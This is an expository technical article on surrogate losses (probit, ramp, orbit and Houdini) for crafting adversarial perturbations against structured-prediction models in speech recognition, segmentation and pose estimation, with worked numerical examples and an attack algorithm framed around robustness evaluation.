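# Surrogate losses for adversarial attacks on structured prediction

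## Task losses and why an attacker cannot follow their gradient

In structured prediction, a machine learning model predicts an output made of many linked parts, such as the words of a sentence, the labels of every pixel in a photograph, or the positions of a person's joints. An adversarial attack makes a small change to the model's input, often too small for a person to notice, to spoil the output. Each task has its own measure of how bad an output is, but these measures generally have no gradient that an attacker could use to find such a change. Attackers, including researchers testing their own models, therefore optimise a differentiable function instead, called a surrogate loss. A poor surrogate can make a fragile model look robust, because the attack fails to find a damaging change that exists.

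### Scores, decoders and task losses

An ordinary classifier picks one label from a fairly short list. A structured predictor picks from structured outputs such as sequences, trees or grids (Keshet, 2014, *Optimizing the Measure of Performance*). Even an image of 100 pixels with two possible labels per pixel has 2¹⁰⁰ possible label maps, roughly 10³⁰. *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Losses for Generative Modeling* (2017) lists handling such exponentially large sets among the key challenges of structured prediction.

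Most systems work in two stages. The model gives every possible output y a number g(x, y), the score of y for the input x. A decoder then returns the output with the highest score:

ŷ(x) = argmax over y of g(x, y)

Decoders don't compute all 10³⁰ scores one by one. If the score is a sum of separate terms for each pixel, the decoder can choose the best label for each pixel separately. If the score also depends on how the labels of different pixels interact, the search can be very hard, and practical systems use an approximation. For general graphical models, the search is NP-hard (McAllester, Hazan and Keshet, 2010, *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*).

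The task loss ℓ(ŷ, y) is a non-negative number that measures how wrong the prediction ŷ is when the correct output is y. If higher is better on the usual measure, Keshet subtracts it from one to get the loss.

Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the edit distance between the system's output and the correct transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The edit distance is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one sentence into the other. If someone says "open the door" and the system writes "open a door now", the sentences differ by one substitution and one insertion, so the word error rate is 2/3, or 67%. The rate can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. For example, "do not open that store" is four edits away from "open the door", which gives 133%. The rate does not measure differences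 in meaning, so "open a door" and "open no door" count as equally wrong.

For semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, the usual measure is intersection-over-union. Take one class, say pedestrians, and count the pixels that the model correctly gives to it (TP), the pixels that it wrongly gives to it (FP) and the pedestrian pixels that it misses (FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

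which is the overlap of the predicted region and the true region, divided by the area that the two cover together. The mean over all classes is the mIoU, and the task loss is one minus it. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, give the reason for preferring it to plain pixel accuracy: on images where one class fills most of the frame, accuracy looks far too good.

Human pose estimation predicts the positions of keypoints, mostly joints, in an image of a person. The percentage of correct keypoints, PCKh, is the share of keypoints whose predicted position lies within a distance αh of the true one, where h is the size of the person's head in the image and α is usually 0.5. With α = 0.5 and a head size of 60 pixels, a wrist predicted 29 pixels from its true position counts as correct, and errors of 31 and 300 pixels count as equally wrong.

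### The attack as an optimisation problem

Anyone can ruin a transcript by replacing the recording with noise, so the attacker's problem only becomes interesting with a limit on the change. That limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Under the common maximum norm, no single pixel or input value may move by more than ε. Cisse and colleagues then write the attack as a constrained maximisation of the task loss:

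maximise ℓ(ŷ(x′), y) over all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In an untargeted attack, the attacker does not care which wrong output the model produces, as long as it is bad. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong output beforehand and tries to make the model produce it.

The attacker in this formulation is usually white-box, meaning that they know the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. Real attackers rarely know this much, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in their survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that white-box tests still matter because they measure the worst case.

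How does such an attacker search? Suppose for the moment that the loss is some differentiable function L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced L near the original input by its linear approximation, L(x) + ∇L · (x′ − x). Within the budget, the largest value of that expression comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction in which its own partial derivative points:

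x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and needs only one gradient computation. It works because many tiny changes add up to a large one. If the input has n coordinates and the partial derivatives have average magnitude m, the linear approximation rises by εmn, and n can be in the thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on models that classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with ε set to 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1. One step raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deeper model, to 89.4%.

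The linear approximation gets worse with distance, though, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the one-step method was a design for speed and makes no claim to find the best perturbation. Several smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and after each step puts the result back inside the budget:

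x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for the projection. Under the maximum norm it amounts to clipping. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has drifted to 0.54 goes back to 0.53. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs; descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliably PGD finds a high loss. For each of five images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. This is good evidence that PGD reliably finds a high loss, at least on the two small image datasets they used. But the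 loss was cross-entropy, a smooth training loss for classifiers, and the experiment did not test whether a perturbed image with high cross-entropy also scores high on some other measure.

### What happens to the gradient

We now use the task loss as L. In the speech recogniser example, suppose the attacker moves the recording by an amount t along a fixed direction, the correct transcript "open the door" scores 3 − t, "open a door" scores 1 + t, and every other transcript scores far lower. The score gap, which is the correct output's score minus the wrong output's score, is then 2 − 2t.

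The decoder returns the correct sentence while t is below 1, so the word error rate is 0. Once t passes 1, it returns the wrong one and the word error rate is 1/3. The derivative of the task loss is therefore zero everywhere except at t = 1, where it does not exist. It is the same at t = 0.99, where the attack has almost succeeded, as at t = 0.2. The score gap decreases at a constant rate of 2 throughout, so the scores contain the information the attacker needs, but the decoder's output does not preserve it.

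The same thing happens in general. There are finitely many outputs of a given size and the scores change continuously with the input, so an output that clearly wins at one input also wins in a small neighbourhood around it, where the task loss is therefore flat. The loss changes only where two outputs tie, and ties ordinarily fill no volume of the input space. A smoother task loss would not help, since the flatness comes from the decoder. *Notes on Latent Structure Models and SPIGOT* (2019) describes the corresponding problem in training networks with an argmax over structures in the middle, where the gradient through the argmax is zero and the layers before it learn nothing.

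The attacks just described fail when the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the one-step method returns the original input unchanged, and PGD stays wherever it started. With random starting points, PGD only guesses at random, which is a bad way to search a space with so many dimensions. If a score is linear in the input, with n weights all of size m, a perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by about εm√n, while the sign step shifts it by εmn. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the sign step shifts the score about 388 times as far as a typical random perturbation.

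Classification has the same problem, since its error is also discontinuous. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) start from this observation in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. But according to Cisse and colleagues, the usual classification surrogates have a well-established relation to the error rate, while the relation between surrogate and task loss is not well established for the surrogates commonly used in speech, segmentation and pose estimation.

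Training runs into the same jumps when the model's weights change, and the literature on training has a partial answer. McAllester and colleagues proved that the *expected* task loss, the average over all the inputs the model may receive, can have a gradient with respect to the weights even though the outputs are discrete. A small change in the weights slightly moves the boundary between two outputs, and the share of inputs that the boundary passes over grows smoothly with the size of the change. But this argument needs a continuous spread of inputs to average over. The attacker has only one recording or photograph, and the task loss on a single input still jumps unless the attacker averages over something else.

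### Losses that do not split into parts

PCKh is fairly simple to repair. It is an average over keypoints, so one could replace the hard cut-off for each keypoint with a smooth slope and add up the results. The mIoU cannot be repaired pixel by pixel in the same way, and a small example shows why.

Suppose we compare two predictions, each with ten wrong pixels, on an image with 90 pixels of class A and 10 of class B.

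| Mistake | Pixel accuracy | IoU of A | IoU of B | mIoU | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten A pixels labelled B | 90% | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Ten B pixels labelled A | 90% | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but an attacker who can flip ten pixels and wants a low mIoU should choose B.

Giving B pixels more weight than A pixels would not fix the sum exactly, because the effect of a wrong pixel on the mIoU depends on the model's predictions for the other pixels. If we start with a perfect prediction and change A pixels to B one at a time, the first mistake lowers the mIoU by 0.051 and the tenth by only 0.019, because the false B region is already large by then. No fixed set of weights, even with a separate weight for each class, therefore adds up to the right total. A loss with this property is called non-decomposable.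 The word error rate is also non-decomposable. If a recogniser drops the first word of "open the door", every remaining word is in the wrong position, yet the edit distance is 1, which we can find only by comparing the whole sentences.

### The surrogate and the default choice

An attacker on a structured predictor therefore needs a function that has a nonzero gradient even before the output changes, and that follows the task loss closely enough that increasing the function also increases the task loss. Keshet introduces surrogate losses for training, as functions closely related to the cost but easier to minimise. In an attack, the model's parameters stay fixed and the attacker changes the input to maximise the surrogate.

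The most convenient surrogate is the loss the model was trained on. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish the training loss, the attack loss and the evaluation loss (the task loss), and note that attackers typically derive the attack loss from the training loss. They do so because the training loss is already differentiable and the code for it exists. Segmentation models train on per-pixel cross-entropy. Pose models often train on the squared error of heat maps, which are images showing how likely each pixel is to be a given joint. The speech model that Cisse and colleagues attacked trains on the connectionist temporal classification loss, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways a transcript can line up with the audio.

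These losses produce good models, but none of them includes the task loss. Pixel-wise cross-entropy, for instance, does not account for how small class B is. Cisse and colleagues expect at most "a high positive correlation" between such a proxy and the task loss. Robey and colleagues show that even in plain classification, an attacker can maximise the cross-entropy and still fail to find a misclassification that was possible within the budget. Attacking with the default loss is a reasonable first attempt, but if the attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

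The alternatives design the surrogate around the task's measure. The Houdini loss multiplies the task loss by a probability computed from the score gap. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) introduces a simpler surrogate for accuracy on graphs whose nodes can have several labels at once, because existing surrogates assumed one class per node. Its attack loss takes the model's raw output for each label, flips its sign if the label does not apply, passes it through a sigmoid, and averages the results. A confidently correct prediction contributes nearly one and a confidently wrong one nearly zero, so the average is a smooth approximation of the fraction of labels predicted correctly, which the attacker tries to lower. Accuracy is about the easiest measure to approximate, but allowing several labels per node still required a new loss.

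Many papers on attacks use "surrogate model" to mean a network, not a loss. A black-box attacker sees only a system's outputs, so they have no gradients to follow. They can craft the perturbation on another network whose gradients are available and hope that it also fools the intended victim, as adversarial examples often do. "Stand-in model" is a safer name for that network, because a surrogate loss replaces a measure whose gradient is useless even to an attacker with full access to the model. Some attacks need both. Cisse and colleagues, for example, used the Houdini loss to make adversarial recordings on their own speech recogniser, then played them to Google Voice, whose internals they could not see.

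## Smoothing the task loss: probit, ramp and orbit losses

The Houdini loss grew out of research on training structured predictors, where the flat task loss is an obstacle too. In training, the input x stays fixed and the parameters w change, so the gradients in this section are gradients with respect to w. Most of the work also assumes a linear model, whose score is

g(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

The feature vector φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describe how well output y fits input x. In a speech recogniser, one number could measure the acoustic evidence for a "d" in the part of the recording where y has a "d".

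### Log, hinge, ramp and probit loss

McAllester and Keshet (2011), in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*, compare four surrogates for a task loss between 0 and 1. In the notation used so far, with y′ running over all possible outputs, they are:

log loss = ln Σ exp g(x, y′) − g(x, y)

hinge loss = max [g(x, y′) + ℓ(y′, y)] − g(x, y)

ramp loss = max [g(x, y′) + ℓ(y′, y)] − max g(x, y′)

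probit loss = the average of ℓ(ŷ, y) when the decoder uses w + u instead of w, and u is Gaussian noise

The log loss converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct output's probability, without using the task loss. The hinge loss is zero only if the correct output outscores every wrong output by at least that output's task loss. Otherwise, it equals the largest shortfall. The ramp loss compares each output with the highest-scoring output instead of the correct one. It is the maximum, over all outputs, of the task loss minus the gap between the highest score and that output's score. The probit loss is the average task loss of the predictions when random noise is added to the parameters.

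Suppose the correct transcript "open the door" scores 1.0, "open a door" scores 3.0 and "open a door now" scores 2.9. The decoder returns "open a door", for a word error rate of 0.33. Adding each transcript's task loss to its score gives 1.0, 3.33 and 3.57. The hinge loss is then 3.57 − 1.0 = 2.57, the ramp loss is 3.57 − 3.0 = 0.57, and the log loss is 2.71. If the score of the correct transcript fell to −99, the hinge loss would rise to 102.57 while the ramp loss stayed at 0.57. McAllester and Keshet prove that, in general, the hinge loss is never below the ramp loss and the ramp loss is never below the task loss. The probit loss can't be computed from these three scores alone, because noise in the parameters moves the scores of similar transcripts together.

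The differences are easiest to see with only two outputs and a task loss of 1 for the wrong one. Each surrogate then depends only on the score gap, or margin, m. The log loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), and the ramp loss is the hinge loss capped at 1. If the difference between the two feature vectors has length 1, the probit loss is the probability that a standard normal variable γ is at least m.

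| Loss | m = 1 | m = −1 | m = −5 | Slope at m = −1 | Slope at m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.31 | 1.31 | 5.01 | −0.73 | −0.99 |
| Hinge | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probit | 0.16 | 0.84 | nearly 1 | −0.24 | −0.0000015 |

The log and hinge losses keep growing as the wrong output's score rises further above the correct output's, so a single training example that the model cannot fit can have a large influence on the parameters. The ramp and probit losses are bounded, and their slope vanishes once an output is badly wrong, so that example has almost no effect on training.

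This is useful if some of the training labels are wrong. Do, Le and colleagues (2008) extended the ramp loss to structured outputs in *Tighter Bounds for Structured Estimation*. They also shuffled 20% of the labels in six ordinary classification datasets. On a dataset of letters, the ramp loss then gave 63.0% accuracy, against 50.1% for its convex, hinge-type counterpart. On a DNA dataset the gain was only 0.4 points, and with clean labels the two losses did about equally well on most of the datasets. On a structured task, aligning pairs of protein sequences, the ramp loss raised the share of correctly recovered matches from 0.472 to 0.488.

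An attacker starts at the other end of the scale, with an input that the model decodes correctly, often by a wide margin. At a margin of m = 5, the hinge and ramp losses have zero gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot leave the starting point. The probit loss has a slope of −0.0000015 there, and the log loss has a slope of −0.0067. The hinge loss is unbounded, so boundedness does not explain the zero gradient.

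### Probit loss: averaging over noisy parameters

Keshet, McAllester and Hazan (2011) introduced the structured probit loss in *PAC-Bayesian Approach for Minimization of Phoneme Error Rate* to train a recogniser of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The noise vector u contains one independent standard normal number for each parameter. For each draw of u, the decoder finds the best output under w + u, and the probit loss is the average task loss of those outputs. It is therefore the exact error rate of a system that adds fresh noise to its parameters before every prediction.

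In the earlier example with two transcripts, the score gap was 2 − 2t and the word error rate jumped from 0 to 1/3 at t = 1. Averaging removes this jump. If the difference between the two feature vectors has length 1 for every t, the probit loss is 1/3 times the probability that γ is at least 2 − 2t. This gives 0.018 at t = 0.2, 0.164 at t = 0.99 and 0.280 at t = 1.5. The slope of the probit loss in t is 0.07 at t = 0.2 and 0.27 at t = 0.99, while the slope of the word error rate is zero at both points.

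The amount of smoothing depends on the length of w. Multiplying every parameter by ten changes no prediction, but it makes the score gap ten times larger while the noise stays the same size. At t = 0.2 the gap becomes 16, the chance that the noise closes it falls below 10⁻⁵⁰, and the loss is practically flat again. As w grows, the probit loss approaches the task loss and loses its useful gradient.

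How does one differentiate an average of discontinuous values? Keshet gives the derivation in his review. Write v = w + u for the noisy parameters. The task loss of the output decoded with v depends on v alone, so w enters the average only through the density of v, which is proportional to exp(−‖v − w‖²/2). Differentiating that density with respect to w multiplies it by v − w, which is u. The gradient is therefore

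∇ probit loss = average over u of [u · ℓ(ŷ, y)], with ŷ decoded under w + u

Each training step moves w slightly against this gradient. (The update printed in Keshet's review has a plus sign where descent needs a minus; the 2011 paper has the correct sign.) The formula only requires decoding and scoring the finished output, not differentiating the task loss or the decoder, so word error rate and intersection-over-union work as well as any simpler measure.

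The drawback is that many decodings are needed. A single noise vector gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, as *Perturbation Models and PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* by Keshet, Maji and colleagues points out, but the estimate is very noisy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that would change the output. If w is long, nearly every sample then gives the same output and the same task loss, so the average contains almost no information.

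Keshet and colleagues dealt with this by importance sampling. They moved the centre of the noise from zero to the unit vector that points from the features of the predicted output to those of the correct output. To correct for the changed distribution, they weighted each sample by the ratio of the two densities. They also decoded with both w + u and w − u and used the difference between the two task losses, so that noise vectors that have no effect cancel out. Even so, they used 1,000 noise vectors per training step, or about 2,000 decodings.

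Keshet and colleagues tested the probit method on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded English sentences with phoneme labels. Its phoneme error rate was 30.2%, against 33.4% for an online algorithm that used the same features and supplied the starting weights. Batch-trained large-margin hidden Markov models, an older type of speech model, had a lower error rate of 28.2%. Keshet and colleagues think this may be because those models are more expressive. With a wider window of audio for each decision, the probit method's error rate fell to 28.6%.

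### Ramp loss and direct loss minimisation: two decodings

The ramp loss needs no sampling. Each of its two maxima is a score (plus, in the first, a task loss that does not depend on w), and the gradient of a score is a feature vector. If ŷ is the ordinary prediction and ŷ⁺ is the output that maximises g(x, y′) + ℓ(y′, y), the gradient is φ(x, ŷ⁺) − φ(x, ŷ). A training step with step size η is

w ← w + η [φ(x, ŷ) − φ(x, ŷ⁺)]

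The search for ŷ⁺ is loss-augmented decoding, which looks for an output with both a high score and a high task loss. In the example with three transcripts, ŷ is "open a door" and ŷ⁺ is "open a door now", so the step raises the score of the first relative to the second. The step does not use the correct transcript directly. The hinge loss uses φ(x, y) in place of φ(x, ŷ), so it needs only the loss-augmented decoding.

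McAllester and colleagues derived almost the same step from the task loss. Their method, direct loss minimisation, maximises g(x, y′) + βℓ(y′, y) in the second decoding, where β is a small weight on the task loss. They proved that the average difference between the two feature vectors, divided by β, approaches the gradient of the expected task loss as β goes to zero.

The proof is easiest to follow with two outputs. Adding βℓ to the scores changes the decoded output only for inputs near the decision boundary. The share of such inputs is proportional to β times the difference in task loss, and each contributes the difference between the two feature vectors. Moving w a small distance also changes the output only for inputs near the boundary. Their share is proportional to how far the move shifts the score gap, and each contributes the difference in task loss. Both calculations multiply the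 density of inputs at the boundary, the difference in task loss and the difference in features, so the limit of small β gives the gradient exactly.

The two methods differ mostly in scale. Keshet observes that the length of w in the ramp loss corresponds to 1/β, because multiplying w by a large number has the same effect on the loss-augmented decoding as making β small.

In practice, McAllester and colleagues used a β of 1.1, which is not small, to place phoneme boundaries in TIMIT recordings. They chose it by trying several values on held-out data. After training on 1,796 recordings, their system put 86.0% of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the hand-marked position, compared with 80.0% for the best earlier result they list. They also tried reversing the sign of β, which moves w towards a better output instead of away from a worse one. Both versions have the same limit, but the reversed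 one was more accurate at finite β. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) reports the opposite result for deep networks, so the choice of sign seems to be an empirical matter.

Loss-augmented decoding is the weak point of all these methods. Many decoders build the best output from the best smaller pieces, which works because the score is a sum over the pieces. This still works after adding the task loss only if the task loss is a sum over the same pieces. The number of wrong pixels is such a sum, because each wrong pixel adds one to it regardless of the other pixels. Intersection-over-union is non-decomposable, so the decoder can no longer treat the pixels separately. Loss-augmented decoding is still possible in some non-decomposable cases. Keshet mentions a branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of outputs at once, and *Training Deep Neural Networks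 via Direct Loss Minimization* contains a special algorithm for average precision, a ranking measure. Otherwise, one has to replace the task loss with a simpler one.

That substitution can do harm. Keshet, Maji and colleagues trained models to separate an object from its background, using 25 photographs for training and 25 for testing. The task loss was one minus the intersection-over-union of the object. A probit-type method, with noise from a distribution that keeps certain parameters positive, could use this loss directly and reached 5.29%. A hinge-loss method that counted wrong pixels in its loss-augmented decoding reached 6.66%, but improved to 5.63% when they set the loss in that decoding to zero everywhere. On this small test set, ignoring the task loss worked better than replacing it with a count of wrong pixels.

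### Orbit loss: one decoding

Karmon and Keshet (2015), in *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss*, wanted a loss that accepts any task loss, like the probit loss, but doesn't require thousands of decodings. They decode once, without noise, and then consider the effect of noise on only two outputs, the correct y and the prediction ŷ.

The derivation begins with the difference between their feature vectors, scaled to length 1:

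δφ = [φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ)] / ‖φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ)‖

If the prediction is correct, δφ is zero by definition. If not, w · δφ is the score gap in units of the feature difference, and it is negative or zero because ŷ has the highest score. After the noise u joins the parameters, ŷ is still ahead of y if

(w + u) · δφ < 0, which is the same as −u · δφ > w · δφ

The vector u may have thousands of components, but the inequality contains only its component along one unit vector. For independent standard normal components, that projection is itself a single standard normal number, whatever the dimension. One can therefore replace −u · δφ with γ and write the orbit loss as

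orbit loss = P[γ > w · δφ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

No sampling is necessary, because the probability is the area under the normal curve to the right of w · δφ. Its derivative is minus the height of the curve at that point. With ŷ held fixed, the gradient is

∇ orbit loss = −(1/√2π) · exp(−(w · δφ)²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · δφ

A training step adds a multiple of δφ to w, which raises the correct output's score relative to the prediction's. The step is larger when the prediction's task loss is higher, and smaller when the prediction's score is far above the correct output's. For a prediction with a word error rate of 2/3 and w · δφ = −0.5, the probability is 0.69, the orbit loss is 0.46 and the gradient has length 0.23. At w · δφ = −5, the loss is almost exactly 2/3 and the gradient's length is about 0.000001.

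Since ŷ always scores at least as high as y, the probability is never below one half, so the orbit loss of a wrong prediction lies between half and all of its task loss. The formula smooths the loss on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but when w changes enough for the correct output to score highest, the loss jumps from half the task loss to zero.

Karmon and Keshet connect the orbit loss to the probit loss by moving the task loss inside the average over noise, which makes the orbit loss an approximation. The probit loss uses the task loss of a new prediction decoded for each noise vector, while the orbit loss always uses the task loss of the original ŷ. The two agree if the noise leaves the prediction unchanged, which Karmon and Keshet assume for sufficiently small noise. But Gaussian noise of unit variance is not always small. Taken literally, the assumption also removes the smoothing,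 because a wrong prediction that never changes scores higher than the correct output with probability 1, so both losses equal the plain task loss.

The orbit loss can approximate the probit loss poorly when several wrong outputs have similar scores. Suppose the prediction has a task loss of 1/3, an unrelated output with a task loss of 1 scores almost the same, and the correct output scores far below both. With noise added, each wrong output scores highest about half the time, so the probit loss is about 0.67, but the orbit loss is about 0.33. Karmon and Keshet acknowledge that their bound between the two losses depends on the distance from the prediction to its nearest competitor, and they list a better bound as future work.

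### How the losses compared in training

Karmon and Keshet's most complete comparison uses recordings of vowels. Each recording contains one vowel between consonants, and the model must find where the vowel begins and ends. The baseline is the structured perceptron, an older method that adds φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ) to w after every mistake, however bad the mistake was. The errors below allow no tolerance around the hand-marked times.

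| Method | Decodings per step | Error at vowel start | Error at vowel end | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1 | 1.39 | 4.39 | 24 min |
| Orbit loss | 1 | 1.31 | 4.18 | 25 min |
| Direct loss minimisation | 2 | 1.43 | 3.92 | 45 min |
| Ramp loss | 2 | 6.51 | 8.57 | 46 min |
| Probit loss, 100 samples | 100 | 5.22 | 4.83 | 36 h 47 min |

The training times closely follow the number of decodings. The probit loss took about 89 times as long to train as the orbit loss, and it was still less accurate than the perceptron. Its low accuracy is probably due more to poor training than to the loss itself. When Karmon and Keshet trained with a tolerance of 20 milliseconds at the vowel's start, the probit error rose to 6.60, although a tolerance can only reduce the error of a given set of predictions. They also used a tenth as many noise vectors as the 2011 phoneme recogniser.

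On phoneme alignment with only 150 training recordings, a model trained with the orbit loss placed 84.4% of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of their correct positions. Direct loss minimisation reached 81.0%, the structured hinge loss 79.4% and the ramp loss 72.7%. Karmon and Keshet could not train with the probit loss in a reasonable time. On handwritten digits, where the task loss was the error rate, the orbit loss gave 8.34% errors and the perceptron 8.54%. The gap widened when they counted some randomly chosen confusions between digits twice as heavily as others, with an average task loss of 11.13% for the orbit loss and 13.28% for the perceptron.

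These results support including the task loss in the training step, but they are weaker evidence for the Gaussian smoothing. Karmon and Keshet report that the exponential factor in the gradient stayed very close to 1 throughout training on both the digits and the phoneme alignment, so they could have left it out. Without it, the update is a regularised perceptron step with a scaled feature difference, multiplied by the task loss.

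The orbit loss and its gradient are exactly zero whenever the prediction ŷ equals the correct output y. This is harmless in training, because there is no mistake to fix. But an attacker usually starts from a correct prediction, so the gradient gives no direction in which to change the input. To get one, the attacker has to replace ŷ in the formula with some wrong output.

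## Computing the Houdini loss and choosing the wrong output

The Houdini loss is the orbit loss with a neural network in place of the linear model, and the attacker differentiates it with respect to the input instead of the parameters. Let z be the alternative output, the wrong output whose score the attacker tries to raise against that of the correct output y. The score gap is

δg = g(x, y) − g(x, z)

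and Cisse and colleagues define the loss as

Houdini loss = P[γ > δg] · ℓ(z, y) = Φ(−δg) · ℓ(z, y)

where γ is a standard normal number and Φ(a) is the probability that such a number is below a. The factor Φ(−δg) is close to 0 when the correct output is far ahead, exactly ½ when the two outputs tie, and close to 1 when z is far ahead. In the published definition, z is always the decoder's prediction ŷ. A separate letter is useful because an attacker often has to choose some other output.

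### The gradient and the attack

The task loss compares two finished outputs, so it does not change when the input moves slightly and z stays the same. Only Φ(−δg) changes, and its derivative with respect to the gap is minus the height of the normal curve at δg. If we write

c = (1/√2π) · exp(−δg²/2) · ℓ(z, y)

then the derivative of the Houdini loss is c with respect to the score of z, −c with respect to the score of y, and zero with respect to the score of every other output. The chain rule gives

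∇ₓ Houdini loss = c · [∇ₓ g(x, z) − ∇ₓ g(x, y)]

Suppose "open the door" is correct and scores 3.0, while "open a door" scores 2.5. The gap is 0.5, and the word error rate of the alternative is 1/3. Since Φ(−0.5) is 0.309, the Houdini loss is 0.309 × 1/3 = 0.103. The normal curve has height 0.352 at 0.5, so the gradient weight c is 0.352 × 1/3 = 0.117. The actual word error rate is still 0 and its gradient is zero, but a step towards the mistake that narrows the gap to 0.4 raises the Houdini loss to 0.115.

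An untargeted attack then goes as follows:

1. Start from the original input x, or from a random point within the perturbation budget, and call it x′.
2. Choose an alternative output z that differs from y.
3. Run the network on x′ to get the scores of y and z, and compute δg, ℓ(z, y) and the weight c.
4. Backpropagate from the difference g(x′, z) − g(x′, y) to the input, and multiply the result by c.
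5. Move x′ a small step along this gradient, usually after taking its sign or dividing it by its length, and project x′ back into the budget.
6. Decode x′, compute the true task loss, and keep x′ if it is the worst input so far.
7. Return to step 2 until the task loss is high enough or the number of steps runs out.

Each round needs one forward and one backward pass, while the probit loss needs several.

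For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired output t in the place of y and the current prediction ŷ in the place of z, and then minimises the loss, as Wiyatno and colleagues spell out. The step follows

c · [∇ₓ g(x, t) − ∇ₓ g(x, ŷ)], with ℓ(ŷ, t) in the weight

so it raises the target's score and lowers that of whatever the model currently predicts. When the prediction reaches the target, ℓ(t, t) is 0 and the attack stops by itself.

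The signs are easy to get wrong. For untargeted attacks, Cisse and colleagues suggest using the second-highest scorer "as the target", so it replaces y. An attacker who follows that notation must also minimise the loss, because maximising it would raise the score of the correct output and make the model more robust at that input.

### Why the noise has a scale of one

Unlike the Houdini loss, the orbit loss divides the difference between two feature vectors by its length. For a linear model, the Houdini gap is therefore the orbit gap multiplied by that length. If the length is 4 and the orbit gap is 0.5, the Houdini gap is 2, and the probability is 0.02 with the Houdini loss, compared with 0.31 with the orbit loss.

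Karmon and Keshet divided by the length because noise on the parameters shifts the score gap in proportion to that length. After the division, a single standard normal variable can represent all the noise. A neural network's score is not a fixed feature vector times the parameters, so there is no obvious length to divide by.

There is one case in which the Houdini and probit losses agree exactly. In the binary model of McAllester and Keshet, the label y is 1 or −1, the features are φ(x, y) = ½yφ(x), and φ(x) has length 1. The alternative output is the wrong label, with a task loss of 1. The gap is then

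δg = ½y w · φ(x) + ½y w · φ(x) = y w · φ(x) = m

which is the margin, so the Houdini loss is Φ(−m), the same as the probit loss. The two agree because a noisy binary model makes a mistake only when the noise reverses this one gap. With three or more outputs, the noise can also put another output ahead. The length matters too. If φ(x) has length 10, the probit loss is Φ(−m/10), so a margin of 5 gives 0.31, while the Houdini loss is 0.0000003.

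We can estimate the right scale for the last layer of a network. Many networks compute the score of class k as wₖ · h, where h is the output of the previous layer and each class has its own weight vector. Suppose independent standard normal noise uₖ joins every wₖ. The gap between classes y and z changes by

(u_y − u_z) · h

Each entry of u_y − u_z has variance 2, so the dot product (u_y − u_z) · h has variance 2‖h‖² and standard deviation √2 · ‖h‖. If h has 512 entries with a root mean square of 1, the standard deviation is 32. A gap of 16 is then half a standard deviation, and the noise reverses it with probability 0.31. For the same gap, the Houdini formula gives a reversal probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷.

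Houdini's noise scale of 1 is therefore a choice, and it does not follow from putting unit noise on the weights. A more general version has a scale s:

Φ(−δg/s) · ℓ(z, y)

Dividing every score by s has the same effect on the probability and does not change which output the decoder returns.

### When the weight vanishes

The choice of scale matters in practice because the normal curve falls off very quickly. The table gives the gradient weight for an alternative with a word error rate of 1/3.

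| Score gap | Weight with s = 1 | Weight with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.012 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.008 |
| 15 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.004 |

The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the gap passes about 14, the weight falls below this number and the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a gap of about 5.5. The attack then stays at its starting point, as it would with the raw task loss, even though the formula has a nonzero gradient everywhere.

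Cisse and colleagues expect a small gap in the trained networks they want to fool, and therefore an exponential factor close to 1. This is plausible if the alternative is almost the same as the correct output, but much less so if it is an unrelated sentence, which a good speech recogniser should score far below the correct one.

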